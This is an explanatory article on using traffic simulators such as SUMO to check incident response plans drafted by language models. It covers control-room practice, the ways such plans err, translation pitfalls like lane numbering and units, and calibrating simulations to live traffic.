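# Checking AI-generated traffic plans in a simulator before operators act on them

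## Traffic control rooms, language models and simulators

A traffic management centre is the control room from which a road authority monitors traffic and directs its response to incidents. Its operators close lanes, post detours on electronic signs and change the timing of traffic signals. Researchers have proposed using language models, which are AI systems trained on text to generate text, to draft these measures as an operational plan, meaning a set of actions for one live traffic situation. Such a plan can read well and still make congestion worse. One proposed safeguard is to run the plan in a traffic simulator and show the operator the result before anyone acts on it.

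### The first half hour after a crash

Most crashes reach the authorities by telephone. According to the US Federal Highway Administration's *Best Practices in Traffic Incident Management* (2010), motorists usually call the emergency number, so police, fire and ambulance services hear first. The road authority may hear late, especially if it does not staff its control room around the clock. Callers describe landmarks instead of road numbers, mix up directions of travel and exaggerate, so the operator has to verify the report by turning a camera to the spot or waiting for a patrol. Louisiana's transportation research centre, LTRC, found in 2024 that the state's control rooms lacked a full link to police dispatch computers. Dispatchers passed on what crews at the scene told them, which worked for small incidents but could lose critical information in large ones.

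Once the location is certain, the operator warns drivers, notifies other agencies and sends out service patrols or maintenance trucks. Written procedures prescribe much of this. According to the TMC Pooled-Fund Study's *Transportation Management Center (TMC) Operator Performance* (2026), supervisors in Iowa review sign messages before they go up, and operators there must score at least 97% for accuracy. Other possible actions include lowering speed limits, closing lanes or motorway entrances, setting up detours, changing signal timings or tolls, and adding buses and trains. Several of these actions work only if drivers cooperate. ITS JPO's *ITS for Incident Response* (2026) reports that sign messages in Utah raised diversion rates during incidents by 18%.

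FHWA's *MUTCD 11th Edition* (2023), the US national standard for signs and signals, assigns legal responsibility for temporary traffic control to the public body or official with jurisdiction over the road. In the control room, the operator exercises that authority and can carry out a plan, change it or reject it. Police and fire officers usually command the scene.

Operators have little time to draft and check a plan. In 2023, Maryland's highway incident programme, CHART, took an average of 5 minutes 43 seconds to respond and 33 minutes 4 seconds to clear the lanes. The *Traffic Incident Management (TIM) Gap Analysis Outreach Briefing* cites an older estimate that each further minute of an incident raises the likelihood of a secondary crash by 2.8%. Caltrans (2026), California's transport department, classes an incident as minor if it is expected to last under 30 minutes, intermediate if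 up to two hours and major if longer. A plan that takes twenty minutes to draft and check is nearly useless for minor incidents, so the case for checking plans in a simulator rests on intermediate and major ones.

### What a language model adds, and how it errs

Much of the information an operator needs in those minutes arrives as written text. In *Application and Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Jagadeesh, Iyer and colleagues (2025) used California Highway Patrol logs for 2,777 crashes on San Francisco Bay Area freeways. The logs are time-stamped messages full of abbreviations. A small model, GPT-4o mini, extracted the number of vehicles involved and the number of lanes blocked, and the team judged a sample of its output to be as accurate as a person's. Together with sensor readings, the extracted facts showed that one crash at 4:49 pm involved three vehicles and blocked one lane. Traffic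 speed was already 12 mph below usual before the crash and fell 8.75% in the first few minutes after it.

Language models can also draft plans quickly. In *Large Language Model-Assisted Preparation of Transportation Management Plans*, Sheng, Li and colleagues (2026) further trained six small open models on 843 Wisconsin plans for road works. Even the slowest model took under two minutes on average to write all the operational sections of a plan, whereas engineers take days or weeks to draft and review one. The measures used for road works overlap heavily with those for a crash, although road works are not emergencies.

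The drafts were not good enough to use without review. In the section that lists closures, detours and similar measures, the models proposed 35 to 40% of the measures the engineers had chosen, and only a quarter to a third of the models' proposals appeared in the engineers' plans. Some mismatches were harmless, such as proposing a reduced shoulder width where the engineers had picked reduced lane widths, which the scoring counted as an error. A more serious error occurred on a job where the engineers had planned a shoulder closure, with flaggers passing traffic through a single lane. The model added a full closure of the road, with a fluent justification that the project information did not support. These models had 7 to 14 billion parameters, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of the strongest models of late 2026, but stronger models may still make the same kinds of error.

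A model answering from memory can also name places that do not exist. In the route-planning tests of *CRAFT* (2026), 69% of the stops suggested by a weak open-weight model (one that anyone can download) either had addresses that Google could not confirm or were far from where the model had claimed. Earlier models made similar errors with roads. *Can LLMs plan paths in the real world?* (2024) reports that Google's Gemini connected University Drive directly to route VA-28, although there is a gap between the two roads, and that one set of directions used I-95 South instead of I-95 North. A review, *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025), also lists non-existent traffic regulations and fabricated details in accident summaries as risks.

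Omissions are harder to spot than invented facts. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026) compared disaster reports written by language models with professional ones. The model-written reports covered displacement much less often than the professional ones for Cyclone Idai, but not for Hurricanes Irma and Maria. Generic quality ratings by language models did not track completeness, so a polished draft isn't necessarily complete.

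A language model can also propose a measure that is plausible but wrong. Wei, Wang and Yang (2026) warn in *Virtual Traffic Police* that a model might give green time to an approach that an incident has blocked. A simulator can catch this error because simulated queues will grow on the other approaches while nothing moves through the green. But if the draft leaves out a second blocked lane, the simulator will miss the omission because it will treat that lane as open.

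### One car, one second

Traffic simulators differ in how much detail they represent. A macroscopic simulator treats traffic roughly as a fluid. It doesn't represent individual vehicles, but stores a density (vehicles per kilometre) and a mean speed for each stretch of road, whose product is the flow (vehicles per hour). A microscopic simulator moves each vehicle by rules for following the vehicle in front, changing lanes and choosing a route. A mesoscopic simulator represents individual vehicles or small groups of them, but bases their speed on how full the road is, or on a queue at its end, instead of on the vehicle in front. Macroscopic and mesoscopic simulators run faster and need less data, while microscopic simulators can represent a closed lane or a new signal timing directly. SUMO (Simulation of Urban MObility), an open-source microscopic simulator, is a common choice in research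 on language models and traffic.

Suppose a car in SUMO is doing 15 metres per second on a motorway, 20 metres behind another doing 10. SUMO's standard following rule, which goes back to the physicist Stefan Krauss, limits the car to a speed from which it could still stop if the one ahead braked hard. With a reaction time $\tau$ of 1 second, braking $b$ of 4.5 m/s² for both cars, a gap $g$ and a leader's speed $v_L$, the speed $v$ must satisfy

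$$v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2b} \le g + \frac{v_L^2}{2b}$$

The left side is the distance the car needs to react and stop. The right side is the gap plus the leader's own stopping distance. Solving for the largest $v$ gives

$$v_{safe} = -b\tau + \sqrt{b^2\tau^2 + v_L^2 + 2bg} \approx 12.8 \text{ m/s}$$

(SUMO's code adds corrections for the finite time step.) The program compares this with the speed the car could reach by accelerating, 17.6 m/s, and the driver's preferred speed, say 25 m/s, and takes the lowest of the three. It subtracts a random amount for imperfect driving, perhaps 0.5 m/s, and moves the car forward 12.3 metres. It then decides whether the car should change lane, either to go faster or because its own lane closes ahead. The program repeats this calculation for every vehicle on the network each simulated second.

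At 25 m/s the car would have covered those 12.3 metres in 0.49 seconds, so it has lost 0.51 seconds. The sum of these losses over a trip is the car's time loss, the extra travel time compared with driving at the desired speed. The result depends on parameters such as the reaction time. Analysts have to calibrate these parameters, which means adjusting them until the output matches measured traffic.

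A plan's simulated time loss means little on its own, so it is compared with a baseline run, which simulates the same situation, including the crash, without the plan. The difference between the two is the plan's simulated effect. This difference varies between replications, which are repeats of the same simulation with different random numbers. *LLM-Augmented Traffic Signal Control with LSTM-Based Traffic State Prediction* (2026), a study of a single four-arm junction, ran each one-hour experiment five times with different random seeds (the starting values of the random-number generator) and averaged the results. *SimTIO* (2026), a system in which a language model proposes combinations of traffic measures and SUMO tests them, goes further and gives every method the same trips and the same seed within each comparison. This removes some of the random variation, but not all of it, because a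 detour puts cars in new positions and the same random draws then apply to different situations.

### The check as a sequence

The Bay Area crash of 4:49 pm can serve as an example. The crash is real; the plan and the simulated figures are hypothetical.

1. The report comes in: three vehicles, one lane blocked, with sensor speeds for the road behind.
2. The language model writes a draft plan. It lowers the speed limit upstream and puts a detour message on the last sign before the previous exit.
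3. A program or an analyst turns the draft into simulator input: which lane, from when to when, what speed limit, and what share of drivers will follow the sign. Here the share is 15%.
4. The simulator runs the next hour, five replications with the plan and five without.
5. Comparison with the baseline shows mean time loss on the freeway falling from 240 to 205 seconds per vehicle. On the detour street it rises from 40 to 65, a case of spillover, congestion that a plan moves to neighbouring roads.
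6. An acceptance rule, a set of conditions fixed beforehand, settles whether the plan goes forward as checked. This one requires lower time loss on the freeway in all five pairs of runs and no more than 30 extra seconds on any detour street. If all five pairs improved, the plan passes.
7. The operator sees the plan with its figures and makes the decision.

The weak point in this example is the 15% in step 3, which nobody measured. If only 5% of drivers take the exit, the gain may disappear.

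The sequence also leaves much unchecked. *Large Language Models in Transportation Systems Management and Operations* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists what needs an independent check before an incident commander uses a model's proposal: whether critical facts are missing, whether the proposal follows procedure, whether the resources are available, and whether it has explicit approval. A traffic simulation provides none of these checks. It estimates how the plan would affect traffic, assuming that the facts are right and that resources such as a tow truck are available.

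The check described so far is made during an incident, on one plan, under current traffic and with only minutes available. Most published work instead uses simulators to test a whole system on prepared cases, long before any control room might adopt it. In SimTIO's main comparison, for instance, each case was a fixed file of 2,400 randomly generated trips departing over one hour, and each method could try at most seven candidates. Of the 127 reports that Li and colleagues reviewed, 97 had reached an offline or simulation test against a numerical reference. One described a limited live pilot, and none documented sustained routine use. A high score in such a test is evidence of how often the system's plans help in cases like the prepared ones. The check during the incident is still needed to assess whether the particular plan is likely to help.

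### Simulated plans before language models

Simulating a response plan before using it predates language models. Almohammad and Georgakis (2023), in *Automated Approach for Generating and Evaluating Traffic Incident Response Plans*, cite a 2009 system for Beijing that simulated alternative plans and produced numerical results for each, and a 2018 platform that sent unusual incidents to a simulator. San Diego's Interstate 15 corridor system simulated response plans in live operation during the 2010s.

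Their own study used no language model. For the Attiki Odos motorway corridor in Athens, they built a library of 29 action templates, drawing on earlier research and the procedures of the local motorway, metro and bus operators. Each template was labelled with the types and severities of incident it suited. For a critical road incident, the program selected 21 templates. Seven of them had a setting with two possible values, such as 3% or 4% of travellers switching to buses, which makes 2⁷ = 128 different plans. Aimsun Next, a commercial traffic simulator, could represent the actions for only four of those seven settings, which left 2⁴ = 16 distinct plans to simulate. The baseline scenario contained only the lane closure, and the response scenario added the plan.

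Almohammad and Georgakis repeated this for five incidents. The table gives the percentage change from the baseline, averaged over the simulated plans.

| Incident | Speed | Flow | Density | Delay | Travel time | Mean queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail, critical | −5.7 | +5.5 | −12.8 | −39.0 | −7.0 | −42.7 |
| Planned event, critical | −10.2 | +1.7 | −20.6 | −17.5 | −10.6 | −25.1 |
| Road, critical | +38.8 | −13.3 | −58.9 | −71.4 | −40.2 | −88.8 |
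| Weather, fire or similar, critical | +11.2 | +3.5 | −29.0 | −27.9 | −11.8 | −57.7 |
| Planned event, major | −4.0 | +4.3 | −16.3 | −18.2 | −10.0 | −24.8 |

Delay fell every time, including by 71% for the critical road incident. But the plans for that incident closed an upstream entrance, diverted traffic to other roads and moved some travellers to buses and trains, and flow fell by 13%. Part of the gain probably comes from having fewer cars on the corridor. The modellers set how many drivers would leave, and real drivers might not leave in those numbers.

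The ranking is weaker evidence than the comparison with doing nothing. When all six measures were weighted equally, plan 12 came first and plan 5 last, but the sixteen plans produced almost the same results. This is expected, since two of them differ by only one percentage point in the share of travellers on buses. The study does not report the number of replications, so the order could be partly noise. It also reports no use of the plans on real roads.

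Templates had one practical advantage. Because the team had written every action itself, it could also write Python scripts to reproduce in Aimsun the actions that could be simulated. Plans drafted by a language model, like those from the later system IncidentResponseGPT, are prose with no script attached.

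## Turning a written plan into a simulation run

To run an instruction such as "reduce the speed limit in the area", a simulator needs the identifier of a road segment, a speed, a start time and an end time. When a language model writes the plan in prose, a person or a program has to translate it into these inputs and choose any details the plan leaves out. Those choices can change the simulated result.

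### IncidentResponseGPT

*IncidentResponseGPT* (Grigorev, Saleh and colleagues, 2024) is an early proposal for plans that a simulator could test. In the first step, called guideline synthesis, a language model condenses a 106-page federal handbook on incident management to fit within a model's limited input. The result is a table that matches types of incident to actions and equipment. The model then uses the table and an incident report to write a plan. A road authority could substitute a table made from its own rules. The team also hoped to compare different countries' guidelines by simulating the plans based on each.

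For the simulation, the paper limits a plan to permitted actions. Each specifies a lane, a speed limit, a sign message and a closure status. After a crash on a two-lane road, for example, an action might be "left lane, 40 mph, CRASH AHEAD, closed". A program can check an action in this format before running the simulation. The lane must exist in the simulator's road network, and the speed must be a number within legal limits. An invented road, like the link Gemini once supplied between University Drive and VA-28, would fail this check. A simulation also needs the action's start and end times, which the format leaves out.

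The paper sets out a seven-step procedure for simulating plans and names SUMO as a program that can represent blocked lanes and speed limits. The May 2024 version describes the simulations as planned work and reports no results from them. Its conclusion leaves a formal structure for the plans to future research. Grigorev and colleagues posted the last version in October 2024, and its abstract doesn't mention simulation.

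The team ranked ten actions using TOPSIS, a standard method that scores options by their distance from an ideal option and from a worst one. They rated each action for impact and use of resources. Their calculation treats the highest resource use as ideal, although heavy use is normally a drawback. Closing the whole road, rated 10 for impact and 9 for resources, therefore got a perfect score of 1.0, while diverting traffic to detour routes came ninth. Fixed ratings also can't account for changing traffic conditions. A detour achieves little if the parallel road is full and a great deal if it is empty, and a simulator can calculate the difference.

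### Simulated outcomes and honesty

Grigorev and colleagues also proposed treating good simulated outcomes as a measure of the AI's "honesty". They regard trust and transparency as crucial for AI-generated advice in emergencies, and their system is meant to provide both by displaying its reasoning and validating its plans. The display links actions to handbook instructions, so it might show that the model prioritized a nearby tow truck because the guidelines stress rapid clearance. Validation has the advantage that a simulated delay does not depend on how the model explains its reasoning.

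That independence is also why the measure fails as a measure of honesty, which concerns whether the reasons a model gives are the ones that produced the plan. A simulated result depends only on the plan, the traffic and the random numbers. Suppose one model lowers the speed limit because a queue is forming ahead. Another lowers it because the word "truck" appears in the report, but cites the queue as its reason. The plans are identical, so the simulated results are too. The measure would also penalise a model that reports its reasoning accurately but overestimates the capacity of a detour.

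A simulation can cast doubt on a prediction, for instance if the model predicted shorter delays and the simulated delays grew. To find out why a model proposed something, researchers have to change the report it was given and see how the plan changes. If the model's stated reason for closing a lane is debris, they can delete the debris from the report and see whether the new plan still closes the lane.

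### A stalled truck on a ramp

The paper's worked example is a real record from Liverpool, New York, where a stalled truck closed the ramp from 7th North Street to Interstate 81 southbound one June afternoon. The team gave the record and the condensed table to ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini. ChatGPT proposed partially closing the ramp, temporarily lowering the speed limit, and sending a tow truck and, if there was debris, a cleanup crew. It also listed warning or detour signs as equipment.

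| Proposed action | What the simulator needs | Can SUMO represent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Partial closure of the ramp | Which lane, from when to when | Yes, if the ramp has more than one lane |
| Lower speed limit | A speed, a stretch of road, times | Yes, once someone chooses them |
| Warning or detour signs | The share of drivers who turn away | Only through an assumed share |
| Tow truck | The moment the stalled truck disappears | Not the towing, only an assumed clearance time |
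| Cleanup crew | The moment any debris disappears | No; the record mentions no debris to remove |

Encoding the partial closure literally could produce a false success, even though it looks like the easiest action to encode. According to the record, the truck had already closed the ramp, so the ramp must be closed in the baseline run. The partial closure then reopens part of the ramp as soon as the plan starts, while the truck is still there. Simulated delay falls, and the plan appears to work because of what may be a misreading of the report. A partial closure may not even be possible on a one-lane ramp.

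The tow truck matters most, because it ends the incident, yet SUMO can represent only its effect. Assume that 400 cars an hour want to use the ramp, that nobody turns away, and that the ramp can carry 1,200 cars an hour once it reopens. If it stays shut for $T$ hours, the queue grows to $400T$ cars and then shrinks by 800 an hour. The total delay is the area under that curve:

$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot 400T\left(T+\frac{400T}{800}\right)=300\,T^2 \text{ vehicle-hours}$$

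A 30-minute closure causes 75 vehicle-hours of delay and a 15-minute closure causes 18.75, so halving the towing time removes three quarters of the delay. The towing time that someone enters therefore largely determines the result, and running the simulation doesn't show when the tow truck will actually arrive.

ChatGPT's plan lowers the speed limit but doesn't specify the new limit. The record gives the affected stretch as 0.49 miles, and a cut from 55 to 45 mph would add about 7 seconds to each trip along it, so any simulated benefit would have to come from smoother merging. SUMO derives a car's desired speed from the limit on its lane, so a car that obeys the lower limit shows no time loss even though it arrives later. Analysts who compare plans with different speed limits should therefore use travel time rather than time loss.

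ChatGPT and Copilot matched the stalled truck to the table's entry for an overturned one. Simulating the closure and speed limit they proposed would give the same delay whether or not that match was sensible. Gemini proposed a response vehicle, a temporary lane closure and a sign message. The team judged this plan less detailed, but the closure and sign message fit the permitted form.

### Twenty-one actions and what a simulator can score

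The same group later compared models' plans with human ones on a larger scale, using 200 California incident reports from February 2023 (Grigorev, Saleh and colleagues, 2025, *Automated Traffic Incident Response Plans using Generative Artificial Intelligence*). They had drawn up a list of 21 possible actions after reading about 1,000 reports. They wrote each plan as a row of 21 ones and zeros showing which actions it included. A plan's Hamming distance from the human reference is the number of positions where the two rows differ.

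| Model | Mean distance | Unnecessary actions | Missed actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 2.96 | 237 | 356 |
| GPT-4o | 2.98 | 225 | 372 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 3.52 | 403 | 302 |
| GPT-4o mini | 4.99 | 745 | 253 |
| o1-mini | 6.68 | 1,180 | 157 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8.39 | 1,547 | 132 |

Most of the 21 actions are unnecessary in most incidents, so a distance of about 3 out of 21 is a weaker result than it sounds. The study's figures imply that the human reference contained about 3.9 actions per report. An empty plan would therefore score about 3.9, better than three of the six models. GPT-4o found only about half of the reference actions, and roughly a third of the actions it proposed were not in the reference.

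The scoring also favours short lists. When the team combined models by majority vote, groups with an even number of models did better than those with an odd number, probably because a tied vote counted against including an action. The best group had four models and still missed 1.8 actions per report.

Some of the misses have more to do with the human labels than with the models. The labels include "Evacuate or Secure" in 92 of the 200 reports, and Grok 2 never proposed it, which accounts for about a quarter of its missed actions. These models date from 2024, but a better model would not change which actions a simulator can score.

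The 21 actions can be sorted by how they would enter a traffic simulation:

- Three change traffic directly. They are detours, lane closures and traffic breaks, in which a patrol car slows all the lanes behind it.
- Two work through drivers' reactions: electronic sign messages and SigAlerts, which are California's public warnings of long lane blockages. The modeller has to assume how many drivers respond.
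- Four shorten the blockage: ordinary towing, heavy towing, removing debris and calling animal control. The modeller has to assume how much time they save.
- The other twelve have no effect that a traffic simulator would normally calculate. They are cones and flares (apart from the closure they mark), police or emergency medical dispatch, ambulance, fire department, hazardous-materials team, freeing trapped occupants, transporting occupants, three kinds of notification, a technician to draw blood, and "Evacuate or Secure".

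The boundaries are debatable, since a fire crew, for example, can also affect how long a lane stays blocked. By this count, a simulator can score three actions without further assumptions, and nine at most. Even those three need details that the benchmark leaves out. A 1 beside "Implement Detours" does not specify a road, start time or duration.

In one report in the benchmark, a car had run into trees and was blocking a southbound lane, and there might have been an animal on the road. The human reference listed four actions: police or medical dispatch, a lane closure, animal control and towing. GPT-4o proposed the last three but omitted the dispatch. The two plans would produce exactly the same traffic if simulated with the same assumptions, so the check would miss the omission. Gemini 1.5 Pro proposed 17 actions, including sending an ambulance and freeing trapped occupants, for a crash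 without injuries. A traffic simulation would not count the unneeded ambulance against the plan.

Some answers were unusable before scoring began. Models sometimes returned 6 or 32 values instead of 21, or wrote a Python script to generate the list. Grigorev and colleagues suggest structured output, which forces a model's answer into a fixed format. This prevents wrong lengths and stray text, but a correctly formatted list can still contain the wrong actions.

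### Language models that operate SUMO

A language model can also write the simulator's input. SUMO reads a road network, a file of vehicles and their routes, and a configuration file that links them, and writes its results to other files. *Decoupled Intelligence* (2026) divides this work among agents, which are language models that can run tools. One builds the traffic demand and may use only the latest validated network file. Another writes the configuration and starts SUMO. A third reads the output and describes it in words to a planning agent, which adjusts the next run.

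*SUMO-MCP* (2025) starts from a single typed request. In its example, the request is for a simulation of the evening peak in Haidian, a district of Beijing, and a comparison of two ways to time the signals. The agent selects the SUMO tools and runs them in order. The request doesn't specify the number of cars or replications, so the agent or the software's defaults must set both. That may be acceptable for a planning exercise, but during an incident, a simulation with randomly generated background traffic would run properly without representing the traffic actually on the road.

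According to *SimSkill* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), *TrafficSimAgent* (2025) uses high-level agents to organise the tools and low-level agents to control individual traffic elements. The paper notes that such systems generally do not keep what they work out in one task for use in the next, and it presents a system that does. One agent proposes a practice task in SUMO, another attempts it, and a third, the critic, checks the evidence. In about 80 hours of running unattended, the system stored 150 written procedures, many with scripts, and 153 pages of notes.

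Liu and colleagues then tested it on two sets of 40 new tasks with three language models, and independently verified each result. The stored material raised the success rate by up to 25 percentage points, or ten tasks in 40. The model with the largest gain must therefore have failed at least ten of the 40 tasks without the stored material, a high failure rate for an operator who needs one correct run within minutes. The stored material did not help every model, and it did not always reduce the cost of a run.

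### When the file runs but the meaning is wrong

Failures are easy to notice when SUMO stops with an error or produces empty output, but harder to catch when the file runs and simulates something other than the plan. The hypothetical plan for the 4:49 pm Bay Area crash could be mistranslated this way in several places.

Suppose the patrol log places the crash in the #1 lane of a four-lane freeway. California numbers lanes from the median outwards, so #1 is the leftmost lane. SUMO numbers them from the right, starting at 0, so the same lane is lane 3. If an agent enters 1 in SUMO, it will block California's #3 lane. On a straight road, the total delay might hardly change. The error matters more near the exit that the detour uses, because drivers have to get around a blockage on the right instead of the left.

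Units cause similar trouble. SUMO expects speeds in metres per second, so a limit of 45 mph should appear as 20.1. If an agent writes 45, it sets the limit to 101 mph, and a measure meant to slow traffic lets it speed up. Times can go wrong too. If the simulation clock starts at zero when the crash happens, a measure that ends at 5:30 pm should end after 2,460 seconds. If the agent instead counts seconds since midnight, it writes 63,000, and the measure never ends in a one-hour run.

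One of SUMO's default settings can distort the results even when a blockage is written correctly. When a vehicle has been stuck for 300 seconds, SUMO "teleports" it, removing it and putting it back further along its route. This prevents artificial gridlock in large networks, but if a truck blocks a single-lane ramp for half an hour, it also lets the queued cars jump past the truck. SUMO prints a warning, but the run finishes normally and the measured delay is too low.

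SimSkill's critic can automatically check a workflow for valid syntax, successful execution, non-empty output, reproducibility, agreement between reported figures and files, and compliance with the task's constraints. Only the last check concerns meaning, and the critic is a language model. If it misinterprets "#1 lane" the same way as the agent that wrote the file, it will approve the error.

A safer method is to write down what the plan implies before the run and have an ordinary program check the output. For the Bay Area plan, no simulated car should pass through the blocked stretch of the #1 lane while the crash is there. Speeds upstream should fall to about the new limit, about 15% of drivers should take the exit, and no vehicle should teleport. If any of these conditions fails, the run did not simulate the plan correctly, and the operator should not see its delay figures. Passing the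 checks shows that the translation is correct, but not that real traffic would respond the same way, since a simulator can reproduce recorded traffic and still get the effect of a change wrong.

### Letting the model change only a few numbers

Translation errors are rarer when there is less to translate. In Wei and colleagues' "virtual traffic police" design, a language model reads an incident description and sets one number for each affected lane or movement. An ordinary signal controller then controls the signals. SimTIO checks the actions its model proposes, but Wei and colleagues restrict their model much further, since it cannot close a road, write a sign message or switch a light.

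The tests used two controllers. A max-pressure controller gives green to the combination of movements with the highest weighted pressure, where pressure is roughly the queue before the junction minus the queue after it. Model predictive control forecasts the queues several steps ahead and chooses the timings with the lowest predicted penalty. For both controllers, the model adjusts a number that represents saturation flow, the rate at which cars can leave a lane while the light is green. If a lane is completely blocked, that number should be zero.

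The exact weight matters, as a simplified case shows. Suppose a blocked lane has a pressure of 40 cars and the competing movement has 25. With normal weights of 1, the controller gives green to the 40 cars that cannot move. In one road-works example, a model with only a basic prompt set the blocked lane's weight to 0.7, which here would give a pressure of 28, still above 25. With instructions to reason step by step, the model set the weight to 0.5. That would give a pressure of 20 and send the green to the other movement, but only until the blocked queue passes 50 cars. After the system retrieved similar past incidents from a small database, the model set the weight to 0, which works however long the queue grows.

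Wei and colleagues simulated four kinds of incident at a single junction in SUMO. The table shows some of their results with the model DeepSeek-V3. The first three rows give average delay in seconds, and the last gives the share of elderly pedestrians who finished crossing while the light was green.

| Incident, controller and traffic | No language model | Basic prompt | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
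| Crash, max-pressure, heavy | 305.5 | 262.8 | 232.3 |
| Road works, predictive, moderate | 54.8 | 59.8 | 49.5 |
| Ambulance, predictive, heavy | 50.4 | 65.7 | 4.2, then 1.9 |
| Elderly pedestrians, max-pressure, heavy | 29.7% | 4.1% | 84.5%, then 98.7% |

The full system beat the ordinary controller in every row. With the basic prompt, the model helped after the crash but did worse than using no language model in the other three rows. The most serious result was for pedestrians. At 0.7 metres per second, an elderly person covers 21 metres in the 30-second minimum green, less than the width of eight normal lanes, so the controller must hold the green longer. With the basic prompt, the share who finished crossing in time fell from 29.7% to 4.1%. The model could not order conflicting greens because the controller kept its fixed set of signal phases, but badly chosen weights still left people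 in the road.

The database contained three crash cases and three road-works cases, but none involving ambulances or slow pedestrians. For those incidents, the table gives results for the first encounter and then for a repeat of the same incident. The improvement on the repeat shows that the system can reuse a stored lesson, but it is weaker evidence about how the system handles new incidents. Results on first encounters also depended on the model. With GPT-4o and the max-pressure controller in heavy traffic, the ambulance delay was 71.0 seconds on the first encounter, hardly better than the 71.5 seconds with the basic prompt.

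A second prompt has a language model check whether each set of weights changes capacity in the right direction, by an amount that suits the incident, and only in the affected lanes. The algorithm as printed stores the verdict in the database for future use and sends the weights to the controller whatever the verdict. Wei and colleagues list a safety filter as future work. They used SUMO to evaluate the whole system on prepared incidents, but the design doesn't include simulating new weights before the junction uses them. Adding that step would need almost no translation, because the weights are already numbers that the simulated controller accepts.

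## Matching the simulator to current traffic

Even when a plan needs little translation, the simulator has to start from the traffic currently on the road. SimTIO's researchers generated the traffic for their cases, so they knew exactly how many cars it included. A control room has to estimate the number from detectors that miss cars and reports that are minutes old.

### What the simulator needs to know

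*Traffic Analysis Toolbox Volume III* (Wunderlich, Vasudevan and Wang, 2019), the US federal guidelines for microscopic simulation, explains where analysts can find road layouts, signal timings, traffic counts and incident records. The guidelines are for planning studies, where analysts have far more time than an operator does. The table adapts the guidelines' list of sources to a check made during an incident.

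| Input | Usual source | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Road network | Maps, aerial photographs, construction drawings | Road works or a temporary speed limit missing |
| Vehicles already on the road | Detectors, cameras | Stretches without detectors, faulty detectors |
| Demand for the next hour | Counts from similar days, adjusted to the latest counts | Counts taken in a queue, which are too low |
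| Signal state | Records of the signal system | Files that differ from what the junction is running |
| Lanes blocked | Police logs, cameras | A blocked lane missing from the first report |
| Time until the road is clear | Crews at the scene, records of past incidents | A guess, often made before a tow truck arrives |

A control room can prepare the road network and signal programs in advance, but the other inputs change by the minute. For the network and signal programs, Wunderlich and colleagues advise using spot checks in the field as well as the agency's files.

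To start with the right number of vehicles on a road, the simulator needs the traffic count and either the speed or the occupancy, which is the share of time that a vehicle is over the detector. Suppose a detector counts 1,200 cars an hour in one lane. If the cars are moving freely at 100 km/h, there are 12 per kilometre, so the simulator should start with 24 on a two-kilometre stretch. If they are queuing at 20 km/h, there are 60 per kilometre, so it should start with 120. *Calibrating microscopic traffic models with macroscopic data* (2024) shows that analysts can calibrate SUMO with such aggregated measurements alone, without tracking individual cars.

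The simulation also needs time to fill its roads with traffic. The Department for Transport's *TAG Unit M3.1 Highway Assignment Modelling* (2026), the British counterpart to the US guidelines, calls for a warm-up period before the period under study. For the Bay Area crash, a control room could start the simulated clock at 4:15 pm, feed in the recorded counts, block the lane at 4:49 and run the simulation up to the present before testing a plan. If it loaded average weekday traffic instead, it would miss that traffic was already 12 mph slower than usual before the crash.

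### Estimating demand from poor counts

Demand is the number of drivers who want to use a road. A detector inside or beyond a queue counts only the cars that get through, so it measures the capacity of the bottleneck. Wunderlich and colleagues therefore recommend counting from before congestion forms until after it has gone, so that the total includes every car that queued. An operator in the middle of an incident can't wait that long and has to rely on detectors upstream of the queue and on counts from earlier days.

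Live systems have long had to match their simulations to current traffic. Lai, Chang and Marquess (2006) described one for predicting travel times in Maryland. Before its simulation could run, the system had to filter the detector data, estimate missing counts, detect incidents and project traffic volumes forward. *San Diego I-15 Demonstration Integrated Corridor Management System* (Dion and Skabardonis, 2015) documents the Interstate 15 system in San Diego, which estimated demand from historical and current patterns. That system also used police incident reports, according to USDOT's *Demonstrating Integrated Corridor Management in San Diego*.

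The counts themselves can be badly wrong. In *Out of the Past*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a SUMO model of 36 junctions in Strongsville, Ohio, from one day of camera footage and detector counts. They checked the city's camera detectors against hand counts in 16 one-hour samples. The detectors were off by more than 180 cars an hour in 14 of them, mainly because they undercounted. The detectors are used mainly to run the signals, and when cars follow one another closely, the detection zone stays occupied and several cars can register as one. The undercount was generally worse in the heavier traffic at 5 pm than at noon.

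Chen and colleagues replaced these counts with their own, using software that follows each car through the footage. The software's error stayed below 120 cars an hour in all 16 samples. They had too few hand counts to check the wire loops buried in the road, so they compared the loops with the tracking software. From the most extreme ratios between the two counts, they concluded that the true number of cars could be anywhere from 0.02 to 19 times a loop's count. Such ratios probably come from quiet approaches, where a few missed cars make a large relative difference.

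Traffic counts don't show which routes cars take, even when the counts are exact. If 500 cars an hour enter a town from the west and 500 from the south, while 500 leave to the north and 500 to the east, the cars from the west might all be going north or all be going east. The four counts would be the same either way. Closing the road from west to north would disrupt 500 cars an hour in the first case and none in the second. In Strongsville, so many combinations of routes fitted the counts that a solver found one in under half a second for each 15-minute period.

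To narrow the choice, the team showed the simulated 5 pm traffic to someone who knew the town's roads well. This expert made 20 comments, confirming that a junction looked right in 12 and asking for changes in 8. A language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, turned the comments into constraints for the solver. The revised simulation had 199,649 vehicles over the day instead of 182,230, an increase of almost 10%. The expert agreed that it was better, but nobody counted the cars at those junctions. The method works on recorded data, and Chen and colleagues leave a live-traffic version to future work.

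### Calibration and validation

After calibrating a simulator, analysts validate it, which means testing it against measurements that played no part in the calibration. The US procedure for calibration has four main steps:

1. Group past days by demand, weather, incidents and the resulting travel times. Each group represents one travel condition, such as a wet morning with a crash. TxDOT's *Section 3*, a worked example from the Texas transport department, calls for at least 100 days of data.
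2. From each group, choose the real day closest to the group's average. An artificial average day could blend a morning with a major crash and a morning without one into traffic that never occurred.
3. Fix what is certain about that day, such as the location of a crash and the number of lanes closed, and adjust the rest. One workable order is to start with the parameters that determine how many cars get through a bottleneck, such as following distance, and then turn to demand and route choice.
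4. Compare the simulated travel times and bottleneck measurements with the observed ones for every 15-minute interval.

The comparison in step 4 has four pass criteria. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of a measure, such as travel time, in one interval across the days in the group.

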